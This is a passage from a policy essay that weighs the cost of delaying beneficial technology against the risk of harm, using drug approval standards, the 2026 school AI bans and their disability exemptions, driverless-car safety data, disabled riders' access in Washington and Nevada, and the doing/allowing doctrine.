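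The best false-approval rate also depends heavily on how likely a drug is to work before it is tested. If drugs for pancreatic cancer had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. A trial that passes half of all useless drugs is hardly worth running, so at that point the best policy under the model is close to approving drugs without one. A lower chance of working would make the standard stricter.

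Average severity scores also obscure the people with the most to gain. Prostate cancer gets a low score because the disease is slow or treatable in most men who have it. A man whose cancer has spread and no longer responds to treatment is in much the same position as someone with pancreatic cancer, but a standard set for the average prostate cancer patient would make him wait longer than the current standard does.

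### Asking patients what they would accept

Severity scores measure how bad a disease is, but patients may not weigh risks according to a formula. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) instead used a survey in which people with heart failure had chosen between imaginary devices. The devices differed in the risk of death, the risk of complications, and how many extra years they offered at a given level of physical ability. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much benefit a patient would want in return for a given risk.

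This gave them values for both mistakes. A false approval exposes patients to the device's risks for no gain, and a false rejection denies them the extra years. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best false-approval rate was 3.2%. It fell below 2.5% for more cautious patients and for riskier devices.

Device makers and the FDA paid for the research, and several of its authors worked for them. The modest result is still fairly believable, because a sponsor hoping for easier approval would have wanted a much higher number. It also suggests that being seriously ill does not by itself make people want a much looser standard. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* says that patients may accept more uncertainty when their disease is progressing quickly or they have no effective treatment, while people with milder, chronic conditions may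 prefer to wait for better evidence.

A regulator can learn about B and C from surveys like this, but not about p, because how badly patients want a drug has no bearing on whether it works. Arguments over early access often confuse the two.

### What AIDS activists won, and what some came to regret

The table's rate for HIV/AIDS is close to the conventional one because the data come from 2010, when good treatment existed. In 1988 most people with AIDS died within about two years of diagnosis, and the FDA had approved only one drug against the virus, AZT. On October 11 of that year, more than a thousand protesters organised by ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, surrounded the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Police arrested more than 170 of them. The protesters wanted experimental drugs sooner and objected to trials that gave dying people a placebo.

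Later that month the FDA issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after the second of the usual three phases of trials. Officials had begun work on them before the protest, so ACT UP can't take all the credit. But activists also shaped a second reform, the parallel track, which Anthony Fauci, the government's leading AIDS researcher, endorsed in 1989. It let people who could not join a trial get the experimental drug from their own doctors while the trial went on. Some lived too far from a trial site, and others were too ill to qualify or could not tolerate AZT.

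The parallel track fits the reasoning about f closely, since it offers the drug to people who would lose everything by waiting, while a trial establishes whether it works. Its first big test was didanosine, or ddI, which more than 20,000 people received before the FDA approved it in 1991. Researchers worried that nobody would join a trial and risk getting a placebo or an older drug if they could be sure of getting the new one outside it. To prevent this, the track was limited to people who could not join a trial, though this relied on doctors to apply the limit honestly.

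In 1992 the FDA added accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improved a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For HIV this was often the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys. The company then had to confirm the benefit in further trials.

A year later the Concorde trial showed how a surrogate could mislead. For about three years it followed 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms, and compared taking AZT at once with waiting until they became ill. Those who took it at once had higher CD4 counts but did not live longer.

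Some of the activists who had demanded faster access now wanted more evidence before drugs were approved. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to give accelerated approval to a new drug, saquinavir, until a large trial was in place to find out what it did for patients. Its members argued that people with AIDS had gained several approved drugs without learning when to take them or in what combination. Other activists were furious, because people were dying while they waited. The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval at the end of 1995.

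The dispute points to a problem with the simple rule, which leaves out how early access affects later research. A weak trial can provide enough evidence for a patient who has to decide today but too little for the many patients who come later. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to pay for a better trial, and patients have less reason to join one. Good evidence can come quickly, though, when a drug works well and the patients are very ill. For another drug, ritonavir, Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group helped design a trial that measured illness and deaths directly. It produced a clear answer within months, and the FDA approved ritonavir in March 1996.

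### Relyvrio and the price of a false approval

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most people die within two to five years of their first symptoms. In 2020 Amylyx reported a six-month trial of its drug, later called Relyvrio, in 137 people. Those on the drug lost physical function more slowly than those on placebo, and follow-up analyses suggested they lived about five months longer. The trial was small, and its result narrowly passed the usual test for statistical significance.

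In March 2022, the FDA's outside advisers voted 6–4 that the evidence for Relyvrio, Amylyx's ALS drug, was not good enough. People with ALS and their families pressed the agency to approve it anyway. In September the advisers voted again, 7–2 in favour, after an Amylyx executive said the company would withdraw the drug if a larger ongoing trial failed. The FDA approved it later that month, reasoning that such a serious disease with so few treatments justified accepting more uncertainty.

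Amylyx announced in March 2024 that the drug had done no better than placebo in the larger trial, which treated 664 people for 48 weeks. In April the company took Relyvrio off the market, as it had promised.

Patients had spent up to eighteen months taking a bitter powder that often caused diarrhoea, nausea or stomach pain. Suppose that a year of this lowered a patient's quality score by 0.02, a loss of 0.02 healthy years. If the drug had worked as the first trial suggested, five more months of life at a quality score of 0.5 would have been worth about 0.21 healthy years. These scores are only illustrative, but with them approval would break even if the drug had a 0.02 / (0.21 + 0.02), or about 9%, chance of working. After the first trial, the chance was surely higher than that. On health alone, then, approval was reasonable, even though the drug turned out not to work.

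The drug's cost changes this. Relyvrio's list price was about $158,000 a year, and Amylyx sold roughly $380 million of it in 2023, enough to treat 2,400 people for a year at that price. American health economists often treat $150,000 as a fair price for one healthy year. By that measure, the money spent on a year's supply could have bought slightly more than one healthy year through other care, about five times what the drug would have provided if it had worked. Insurers paid most of the bill, but some patients faced large charges, and all of them had less money and time for anything else that might have helped. Charging less until the second trial's results came out would have reduced the loss without keeping the drug from anyone.

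The second trial also limited the damage because it was already running, so the mistake lasted a year and a half instead of a decade. Many of its sites were in Europe, where regulators had not approved Relyvrio and patients could not simply buy it. As with practolol, people in one country learned about a drug's faults partly because people in another took part in the test, though this time Americans took the unproven drug. Amylyx also withdrew the drug voluntarily. The FDA had granted ordinary rather than accelerated approval, so forcing a withdrawal could have taken much longer.

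### Huntington's disease and a treatment that cannot be stopped

A more recent dispute concerns AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder that no approved drug slows. Surgeons deliver the therapy into the brain in a single operation. In September 2025 its maker, uniQure, reported that 12 patients on the high dose had declined 75% more slowly over three years than similar untreated patients from a separate study. In November the company said the FDA no longer accepted this comparison as the main evidence for approval, although uniQure believed the agency had agreed to it earlier.

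The possible benefit is at least as large as Relyvrio's, and patients have as little time to spare. *Preventive drugs for Huntington's disease* reports a survey in which 238 participants chose between imaginary drugs. They cared more about signs that a drug was working than about the risk of side effects, and they strongly disliked the option of no treatment.

But C is higher here, because the treatment involves brain surgery and nobody can undo it if a later trial fails. The probability is also harder to judge. Volunteers for an experimental operation may be healthier or better supported than the people in the comparison records, and with 12 patients a few unusual cases could greatly affect the result. A randomised trial would deal with both problems, but some participants would undergo sham surgery and then wait years for a result. Approval limited to specialist centres that follow every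 patient might be a defensible compromise if the FDA thought the drug's chance of working was high enough to justify the surgery.

uniQure complained in part that the standard had changed. The UCLA Anderson Review notes that the FDA's freedom to tighten or relax its standards for each drug helps seriously ill people, but also calls it a "potentially unfair power". Writing down the trade-off in advance would help prevent such unfairness. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) discusses FDA draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which start from an estimated probability that a drug works and update it as results come in. In some cases, a company and the agency could agree on a trial without a fixed false-approval rate, as long as the company justifies the design in other ways. A company with such an agreement before the trial starts is in a stronger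 position than one that has to argue about the comparison group afterwards.

### Exemptions from the school AI bans

Policymakers can also restrict an AI product but exempt the people who need it most. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States stopped most of their students from using generative AI. Such a tool may allow a child who can't hold a pen or follow printed text to take part in a lesson, though a classmate may use it to avoid the work.

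The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium covering nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, with exceptions for assistive technology used by students with disabilities. Under the schools chancellor's policy, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the ban does not apply in any grade to assistive technology that a student receives through an Individualized Education Program (IEP) or a 504 plan. An IEP sets out a disabled student's special education, and a 504 plan lists the adjustments a school must make. The team responsible for the plan decides what the student needs.

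Samuels says the law requires the city to provide the technology in these plans, whatever its AI policy. The city also promises to keep accessibility tools outside the plans, such as those that help students communicate. This matters for children with undiagnosed conditions such as dyslexia.

The exemption may cover less in practice than its wording suggests. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, counts more than 38 classroom programs that the city has dropped or whose AI features it has switched off. A child without a plan who had found one of these programs useful would have to show that it was an accessibility tool. Hidalgo also reports that companion chatbots are banned in every grade with no exemption, and that schools block ChatGPT and Claude in every grade. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, adds that schools had about a week to apply the rules, which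 left little time to check what each student relied on.

New York is also running five small trials of AI tools in high schools, for up to 50,000 students. The Mayor's Office says these are for general education classes, so they will provide little evidence about students in separate special education classes, who may have more to gain. A panel will use the results to recommend what the city should do next. A finding of little benefit for the average student would not show whether the tools help disabled students.

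Los Angeles went further, blocking generative AI on district laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 students, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (Dale, 2026). K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026) says the restriction covers all students for the 2026–27 school year, while Education Week (2026) says it applies until further notice. None of the three reports mentions an exemption for disabled students. The district's separate limits on screen time do exempt use that an IEP or 504 plan requires, according to LAist. Federal disability law would probably require the district to make similar exceptions to the AI ban.

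A student with a legal right to an exception may still find the tool blocked, though. Dale explains that the district's Chromebooks can't open any site or app that the filtering software classes as an AI tool. If that includes a student's writing aid, somebody has to notice and change the filter. Students can still use AI on their own devices, which is a reasonable substitute for families who can afford them.

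Exemptions work best when the main risk is to the user, such as a student who might learn less by relying on AI. The student's own team can then weigh B against C. Exemptions are harder to justify when the risk falls on bystanders. Letting only disabled passengers take driverless cars on the freeway would put fewer cars near road crews, but each car would be just as dangerous to the crews. When a product is risky mainly to its users, a developer can instead start with a small group who have a lot to gain, as Be My Eyes did when it first offered its AI image describer to a limited number of blind testers.

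Whoever grants an exemption must also decide who has to prove what. In a report on school phone bans, LAist quotes a sceptic who worries that families must assert a right and go through a process before their child can use a device. Parents who know the law and can take time off for meetings will manage this more easily. A school could reduce the burden by checking every existing IEP and 504 plan before switching off any tools, and by leaving a tool in place while a family's request is pending.

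## Driverless cars and who gains from their early release

Deciding how safe a driverless car must be before the public can ride in it is much like deciding how much evidence a drug needs before approval. But unlike a drug, a driverless car may become safer with use, because its developer learns from the miles it drives. If so, a regulator who delays release until the cars are safer also slows that learning.

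### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, estimated how many more people could die if buyers had to wait until driverless cars were 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver, rather than 10% safer. Nobody knew how fast the cars would improve or sell, so Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of them. The results ranged from about the same number of deaths under both policies to more than half a million extra deaths from waiting.

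RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios in detail. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer than human drivers by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven by 2060. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep them off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

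A simplified version of the calculation shows that early release saves more lives mainly because safe cars become common sooner. Suppose that 37,000 Americans a year would die on the roads without driverless cars, about as many as in 2016, and that the cars' safety and share of traffic both rise at a steady rate. Early release then saves about 777,000 lives by 2070, and late release about 400,000. These totals are lower than RAND's, which allowed for growing traffic, but the ratio is almost the same. Only about 53,000 of the 777,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, when the cars are still improving and few people own one.

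Whether early release saves more lives depends on how much the cars would improve while they were off the market. If developers could make them 90% safer in five years with test fleets alone, releasing them in 2025 would save about 799,000 lives, slightly more than releasing them in 2020. Kalra and Groves considered such fast improvement without widespread use implausible, because the software learns largely from experience on the road and test fleets were small.

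Kalra herself raised the main objection, which is that a bad crash, even by a fairly safe car, could turn the public against the technology and stop it for years. If a disaster in 2025 took the cars off the road until 2045, when they returned 90% safer, early release would save only about 280,000 lives in the simplified calculation. Even so, waiting until 2040 would be better only if the chance of such a disaster were above about 75%. The objection is a stronger argument for a short wait. Postponing everything by three years would lose about 80,000 lives, which could be worth it if the extra work made a disaster much less likely. Kalra thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

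RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless vehicle company and previously worked on Google's driverless cars, and says this had no influence on the research. In any case, readers can check the model's assumptions and compare them with what is now a large record of driverless cars on public roads.

### Waymo's crash record

The newest figures come from Waymo itself, which in September 2026 published results for 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

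Waymo also gives a more detailed breakdown for the first 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026. The company counts its cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its researchers calculate the crash rate for human drivers from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They also adjust the human rate upwards, because the federal road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records.

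| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |
| All five | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the human estimate for each city. San Francisco accounts for under a third of the miles but more than half of the crashes that human drivers would have had. The overall reduction is still about 71% without San Francisco, and roughly three-quarters with San Francisco included but no correction for unreported crashes.

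The analysis is Waymo's, but it uses crash reports that the company must file with the government, and the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Its coverage is a bigger limitation. It leaves out freeways, so it cannot settle the dispute over the construction zones in California. It also covers too few miles to measure deaths, the outcome used in RAND's model. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths is about one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only three or four deaths in 270 million miles of human driving.

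Waymo's experience also bears on RAND's main assumption. Its injury figures are close to the 75–90% improvement that RAND treated as nearly perfect, and the company reached them after driving less than a ten-thousandth of the miles that Americans drive in a year. Developers may therefore be able to learn most of what they need from a few thousand taxis, without selling cars to millions of people. But those taxis drove on public streets, so Waymo's record supports a small early release more than waiting.

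Crash rates also miss some of the harm. The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone*, a New York Times story, mentions that Waymo's cars blocked ambulances on their way to a shooting in Austin and drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles. A car that blocks an ambulance harms someone who bleeds for longer as a result, even though there is no collision. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that cases of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews had been in the news for months by September.

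Such failures can also happen to many cars at once. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a power cut or software fault can stop a whole fleet, possibly during an emergency that ambulances are responding to. A fleet with a good average record can still fail this way, and such a failure could cause the backlash Kalra feared.

### Blind riders and wheelchair users in Washington

Everyone who uses the roads benefits if driverless cars make them safer, but people who cannot drive have a further reason to want the cars soon, since they could travel alone. The Star describes Ruben Brunt, a 28-year-old with a rare eye disorder who sometimes makes an hour-long journey to San Francisco just to ride in a Waymo. Before his first ride in one, he had never been alone in a car.

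In Washington, D.C., companies may test driverless cars only with an operator on board. Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transport committee, introduced a bill in May 2026 to change that. His bill, the Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), would have let a company run up to 200 driverless cars at first and offer paid rides from January 2028. The city could have refused a permit if the cars posed a greater risk of injury or death than a human driver of average competence. That standard is less demanding than the lower of RAND's two standards.

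The bill required companies to provide an app or website that disabled people could use to book a ride, but it did not require them to provide any cars that wheelchair users could board.

The committee held a hearing on July 13. Fischer and Reinstein (2026), in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*, report that support came largely from industry, business and community groups. Unions, rideshare drivers and some advocacy organisations opposed the bill, worried about safety and about the jobs of some 35,000 gig workers. Disabled residents were on both sides, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*

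Claire Stanley is blind and works for the American Council of the Blind. Some drivers accept her booking, then refuse to take her when they see her guide dog. In *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence*, Stanley (2025) writes that blind Washingtonians face such refusals weekly or even daily, although federal law forbids them. After riding in a Waymo on the West Coast, she asked D.C. officials to give the company a legal way to operate without a driver.

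Kelly Mack uses a wheelchair, and drivers cancel most of the accessible rides she orders from Uber and Lyft. The city runs paratransit, a door-to-door service for disabled people, but passengers must book at least a day ahead. Mack and her husband once went to the airport a day before an early flight because paratransit could not guarantee an accessible vehicle in time. She asked the Council to require accessible driverless cars so that her community would not have to sue to get them.

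Each month of delay therefore means more refusals for Stanley, while Mack gains nothing from the early arrival of cars she cannot board and may even lose from it. D.C. requires taxi companies to make 20% of their fleets wheelchair-accessible, and NOTUS reports that taxis provided more than 166,000 accessible rides in 2025, about 96% of the city's total. On those figures, all other services together provided about 7,000, or 19 a day. If driverless cars took enough ordinary passengers from the taxi companies, the companies would have less money for accessible taxis, which are already short of drivers.

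Some people have both impaired vision and impaired mobility, and people with impaired mobility differ in what they need from a car. Sarah Funes, one of the riders in the New York Times story, is partially blind and partially paralysed, and would take Waymos all the time if she could afford to. Some wheelchair users can fold their chair and move to a car seat, while others have to stay in the chair. Tyson (2025), in *Ground Challenges for People with Mobility Disabilities Autonomous Vehicles Panel*, points out that some wheelchair users also have low vision. Such a person could be turned down by human drivers and also be unable to board a driverless car.

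### Why there is no car to board

Waymo told the hearing that it does not make its own vehicles and had not found an electric one that was fully wheelchair-accessible and could also take its equipment. Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* that electric cars usually have bulky batteries in the floor, where they get in the way of a ramp.

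The problem goes beyond Waymo. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities, a coalition of national organisations, told Congress in its *CCD Letter on Accessibility in Autonomous Vehicle and Surface Transportation Legislation* (2025) that no purpose-built wheelchair-accessible passenger vehicle is on sale in the United States. Owners have to pay for expensive conversions of ordinary vehicles.

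The head of D.C.'s Department of For-Hire Vehicles was unimpressed by Waymo's reply. He told NOTUS that taxi companies are tiny businesses in the same position, since they do not own most of their vehicles, but the city still expects them to provide accessible rides. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a driverless car would need to lower a ramp and strap down a wheelchair automatically, while a taxi has a driver who can do both.

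But manufacturers' choices are also part of the problem. Amazon's driverless taxi company, Zoox, designed its vehicle from scratch, yet it cannot take a wheelchair. Tesla says it is trying to develop one that can. Tyson recalls that industry once resisted lifts on buses, often calling them impossible or too expensive. According to the coalition's letter, 99% of American public buses now have ramps. A firm requirement might therefore speed up the arrival of wheelchair-accessible driverless cars, which companies currently have little commercial reason to build.

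In the meantime, Waymo could pay local partners in D.C. to provide accessible vehicles with human drivers, as it does in some other cities. This would give Mack another way to get around, which might be a good one if the partners had enough vehicles, but she would not have the privacy of riding alone.

A dispute in Nevada shows that even a legal duty to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles can fail. State law requires driverless taxi companies to provide one on request. In August 2026 the state allowed Waymo to deploy 1,000 cars around Las Vegas, though the company had no contract for accessible ones. Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned the state to halt the service. As Fitzgerald reports, the regulator replied that it did not have to respond to petitions once it had made a decision, although state law allows 15 days to file them and Brickl had met that deadline.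 Waymo said it would comply with Nevada's accessibility requirements.

Halting the whole service would also take it away from blind people in Las Vegas. The regulator could have avoided this conflict by asking to see a signed contract before it issued the permit. If a contract takes a few weeks to arrange, riders who can already use the cars would wait only that much longer for the service.

### Setting conditions before or after release

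D.C. let Uber and Lyft in more than a decade ago without requiring accessible rides. The city's for-hire vehicle chief calls this a "big flaw" in the legislation, and wheelchair users still depend almost entirely on taxis. It is easier to impose such a requirement before a service starts, when the company wants a permit and has no fleet to replace. Later, its many customers may object if a new rule makes their rides scarcer or more expensive.

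But holding back every driverless car until some are wheelchair-accessible would be hard on blind people. Suppose 1,000 blind riders would each gain 0.12 healthy years annually from driverless taxis, and 500 wheelchair users would each gain 0.24 from accessible ones because their present options are worse. Each group would then gain 120 healthy years annually.

If a strict condition delayed the launch by two years but let wheelchair users ride from the first day, blind riders would lose 240 healthy years. The condition would be worth this loss only if wheelchair users would otherwise have waited until at least the fourth year. Their experience with Uber and Lyft makes it easy to believe that they would have waited far longer.

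It would be better to launch at once with a binding two-year deadline for accessible cars. Wheelchair users would get the same benefit, and blind riders would lose nothing. But the city might not be willing to take a popular service off the road if the company missed the deadline.

Allen published a revised bill on November 10 that would also have let companies launch before they had accessible cars, but with a much longer deadline for adding them. According to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), companies would have had to start adding wheelchair-accessible driverless cars by January 2032 or within 18 months of such a car entering commercial service elsewhere in the United States, whichever came first. By 2034, 20% of each fleet would have had to be accessible.

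The new bill also limited the city to 800 driverless cars, with no more than 200 per company. One-fifth of 800 is 160 accessible cars. The taxis provided 166,000 accessible rides in 2025, or about 455 a day, which 160 cars could match with about three rides each a day. The requirement would therefore have made a substantial difference to wheelchair users, though not for years. A company without an accessible car also would not have had to act before 2032 unless a rival launched one.

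The committee rejected the bill on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate about lost jobs and public safety, so accessibility does not seem to have been the main reason for the rejection. A month before the vote, Janeese Lewis George, the presumptive next mayor, had called it irresponsible to rush to legalise driverless cars during a jobs crisis (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*).

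The bill's defeat has not yet deprived anyone of a ride. Rogers explains that even if the Council had passed it this year, paid service would have been unlikely before 2028 because funding, reviews and testing had to come first. How much riders lose depends on how long the Council takes to pass another bill and whether that bill has a faster timetable.

How much a delay harms disabled people also depends on what happens to ordinary taxis and rideshares in the meantime. The D.C. Council has passed a separate bill on these services in a first vote and expects to hold the final vote on December 15. Davidson (2026), in *AAPD and DREDF Welcome D.C. Council’s First Vote on For-Hire Transportation Accessibility*, says that companies would have to offer accessible rides through the same apps as other rides and could be fined for long delays or for failing to complete an accessible trip. A 25-cent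 surcharge on other trips would help pay for more accessible vehicles.

This bill could help Mack more in the next few years than the driverless one would have, because it would improve the services she uses now. It would help Stanley less reliably. It forbids drivers to refuse service animals, but federal law already does, and drivers refuse them anyway. If the city enforced the new rule well, Stanley would lose less from a delay in driverless cars.

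### What disability organisations have asked for

The National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed Waymo when the service opened to everyone in Houston in August 2026. In a statement on Waymo's website, one of the federation's officers said that blind riders could count on a car that would accept their guide dogs. Waymo has worked with several disability organisations, including the American Council of the Blind, and The Star reports that it has given money to some of them and uses blind riders' stories in its publicity. These ties are a reason to look for other evidence about how well the cars serve blind people, but drivers were refusing guide dogs long before Waymo could benefit from the problem.

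The American Foundation for the Blind wants D.C. to encourage driverless cars and regulate their accessibility at the same time. In its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026), the foundation urged the Council to set requirements now, before thousands of cars are on the road. It asked for accessible apps, controls and emergency exits, and for a growing number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles that would eventually include driverless ones.

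The foundation's testimony also casts doubt on how well the cars already work for blind people. In its own research, only 49% of blind people who had used a driverless car found it fully accessible. Some had trouble finding the car, and one said it had often dropped them off nowhere near their destination. A blind passenger dropped off a block away may be lost, while a sighted one can usually see where to go. Until companies fix these faults, even the riders with the most to gain from early release would gain less than the advertising suggests.

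The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) is more suspicious of the industry. Carol Tyson, who represents it in Washington, says that companies have paid for research and set up disability advisory councils without making wheelchair-accessible vehicles a priority. DREDF does not believe they will provide access unless the law requires it.

Congress could impose such a requirement through exemptions from federal vehicle safety standards. These standards were written for human drivers, so a company may need an exemption to sell a car without the usual controls. Two proposals in Congress would allow exemptions for up to 80,000 or 100,000 driverless cars per manufacturer each year. Better access for disabled people would be a ground for an exemption, and better access for blind people alone could be enough.

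In its letter, the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities asks Congress to limit this ground to vehicles accessible to all disabled people, including those who stay in their wheelchairs. The American Council of the Blind, the American Foundation for the Blind and DREDF all signed. Evidently, blind people's organisations can want the cars soon and still support conditions for the sake of wheelchair users.

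Tyson describes an earlier, milder proposal from members of the same coalition, under which a company could get the exemption if its fleet included some wheelchair-accessible vehicles. This seems the better rule for the next few years. Under the stricter rule, a car that served blind people well could not qualify on grounds of access until someone had worked out automatic ramps and restraints. The milder rule would allow that car, provided the company also ran others that wheelchair users could board. It would need a minimum share of accessible vehicles, like D.C.'s 20% for taxis, because otherwise a company could comply with a single van.

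### Wheelchair users crossing the road

People who use wheelchairs will encounter driverless cars on the street whether or not they can ride in them. Tyson says modelling and anecdotes suggest some cars speed up instead of stopping when a wheelchair user is in front of them, because developers train the software on images that often include few disabled people. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer quoted in Giles (2026), *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, says the systems often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. A car that makes this mistake may predict that the person will move faster than they can.

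Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* calls the cars' arrival exciting for accessible transport, but only if the city makes sure they reliably recognise wheelchair users in crosswalks.

Waymo's pedestrian figures are reassuring in general, but they do not show whether its cars are safe for disabled pedestrians. Up to March 2026, six of its crashes had injured a pedestrian, compared with 81 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The company does not break these figures down by disability. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, human drivers would have been expected to injure about one wheelchair user. Even if Waymo's cars were twice as dangerous to wheelchair users, they would be expected to injure only one more, a difference that could easily be chance.

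Waiting for more road data would therefore be a slow and unpleasant way to find out how well the software handles wheelchairs. Developers can instead test it with different types of wheelchair on closed tracks and in simulation. The coalition wants a federal rule requiring developers to assess how well their cars detect and respond to disabled people. Such tests would take much less time than a general delay, and their results could help every wheelchair user near the cars, including those who never ride in one.

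### Public transport as the alternative

On September 3, 2026, Uber began offering rides in 15 self-driving cars in London, each with a safety driver. Some disabled campaigners objected that the cars distracted from the lack of investment in lifts and accessible public transport. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, said that the cars do improve access in some ways, but only because of earlier bad choices about public transport. Williams uses the term "the disability diversion" for the habit of answering criticism of a technology by pointing to its benefits for disabled people.

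Public transport has advantages that driverless taxis are unlikely to match soon. Most buses can already take a wheelchair, and fares are low. The coalition's letter cites a government study in which roughly half of working-age disabled adults lived in households with incomes under $25,000 a year. Waymo's fares are around 30% higher than those of other ride services, according to The Star, so many of these adults could not afford to use it often.

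Driverless taxis could also make public transport worse. Fitzgerald cites research finding that about half of ride-hailing trips replace walking, cycling or public transport. The coalition explains that when a transit agency loses passengers, it may cut bus routes and hours, which can lead to cuts in the paratransit it must provide alongside them. A wheelchair user could lose both her bus and her paratransit service because other people switched to cars she cannot board.

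Even a good bus service does not go from door to door, however, and Williams accepts that some disabled people would still need taxis for the last part of a journey. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, fears that driverless taxis will take away the help that drivers give with ramps and luggage, but she is also excited that they could end refusals of passengers with guide dogs. New lifts take years to build, and keeping driverless taxis out of a city does not pay for any. A decision about release today should compare driverless taxis with the public transport that people have now, which in D.C. includes paratransit that can turn a 20-minute trip into an hour.

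A city can also charge driverless taxis for some of the harm they do to public transport. Allen's revised bill set a fee of 7.5 cents a mile. After the program's running costs, half of the revenue would have gone to transit and, for the first three years, a quarter to better transport for disabled people. If 800 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fee would raise $3 million. Transport for disabled people would receive at most $750,000, enough to subsidise some accessible rides. Transit would receive up to $1.5 million, which would be little help if the cars drew away many of its passengers.

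## Whether causing harm counts for more than withholding help

If Waymo's crash figures are right, its driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would, so anyone who only counts injuries will want the cars on the road. But some of the people the cars injured would not have been hurt if Waymo had never deployed the cars, and many moral theories hold that injuring them is worse than failing to prevent injuries to others.

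The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that a harm someone does is harder to justify than an equal harm they merely allow. If the doctrine is true, harm caused by releasing AI should count for more than equal harm from delaying it, because a delay usually just leaves people without help.

### The case for the doctrine and the case against it

Suppose five people are drowning, and you can reach them in time only by driving over a man who has fallen on the road and broken his leg. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* uses this standard example to introduce the doctrine. Most people think you may not drive over him, even to save five others. If the man were instead drowning somewhere else, hardly anyone would object if you saved the five and left him. He dies in both cases, so the difference seems to be that you kill him in the first.

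Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the chain of events that leads to the harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A person does harm by starting the chain, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. A person who fails to stop the chain, or who removes an obstacle that would have stopped it, only allows harm. Doing harm violates a right against interference, while allowing it violates at most a right to help, and Foot thought rights against interference are generally stronger.

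Warren Quinn tried to explain why rights against being harmed are stronger than rights to be helped. He argued that if other people were allowed to injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would belong to the community, which could use it wherever it did the most good. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must take priority, and gives no reason to pick these. Fiona Woollard answers that a body belongs to someone only if others must not damage it and are not entitled to use it whenever they need help. People therefore need both a rule against doing harm and permission to allow some harm.

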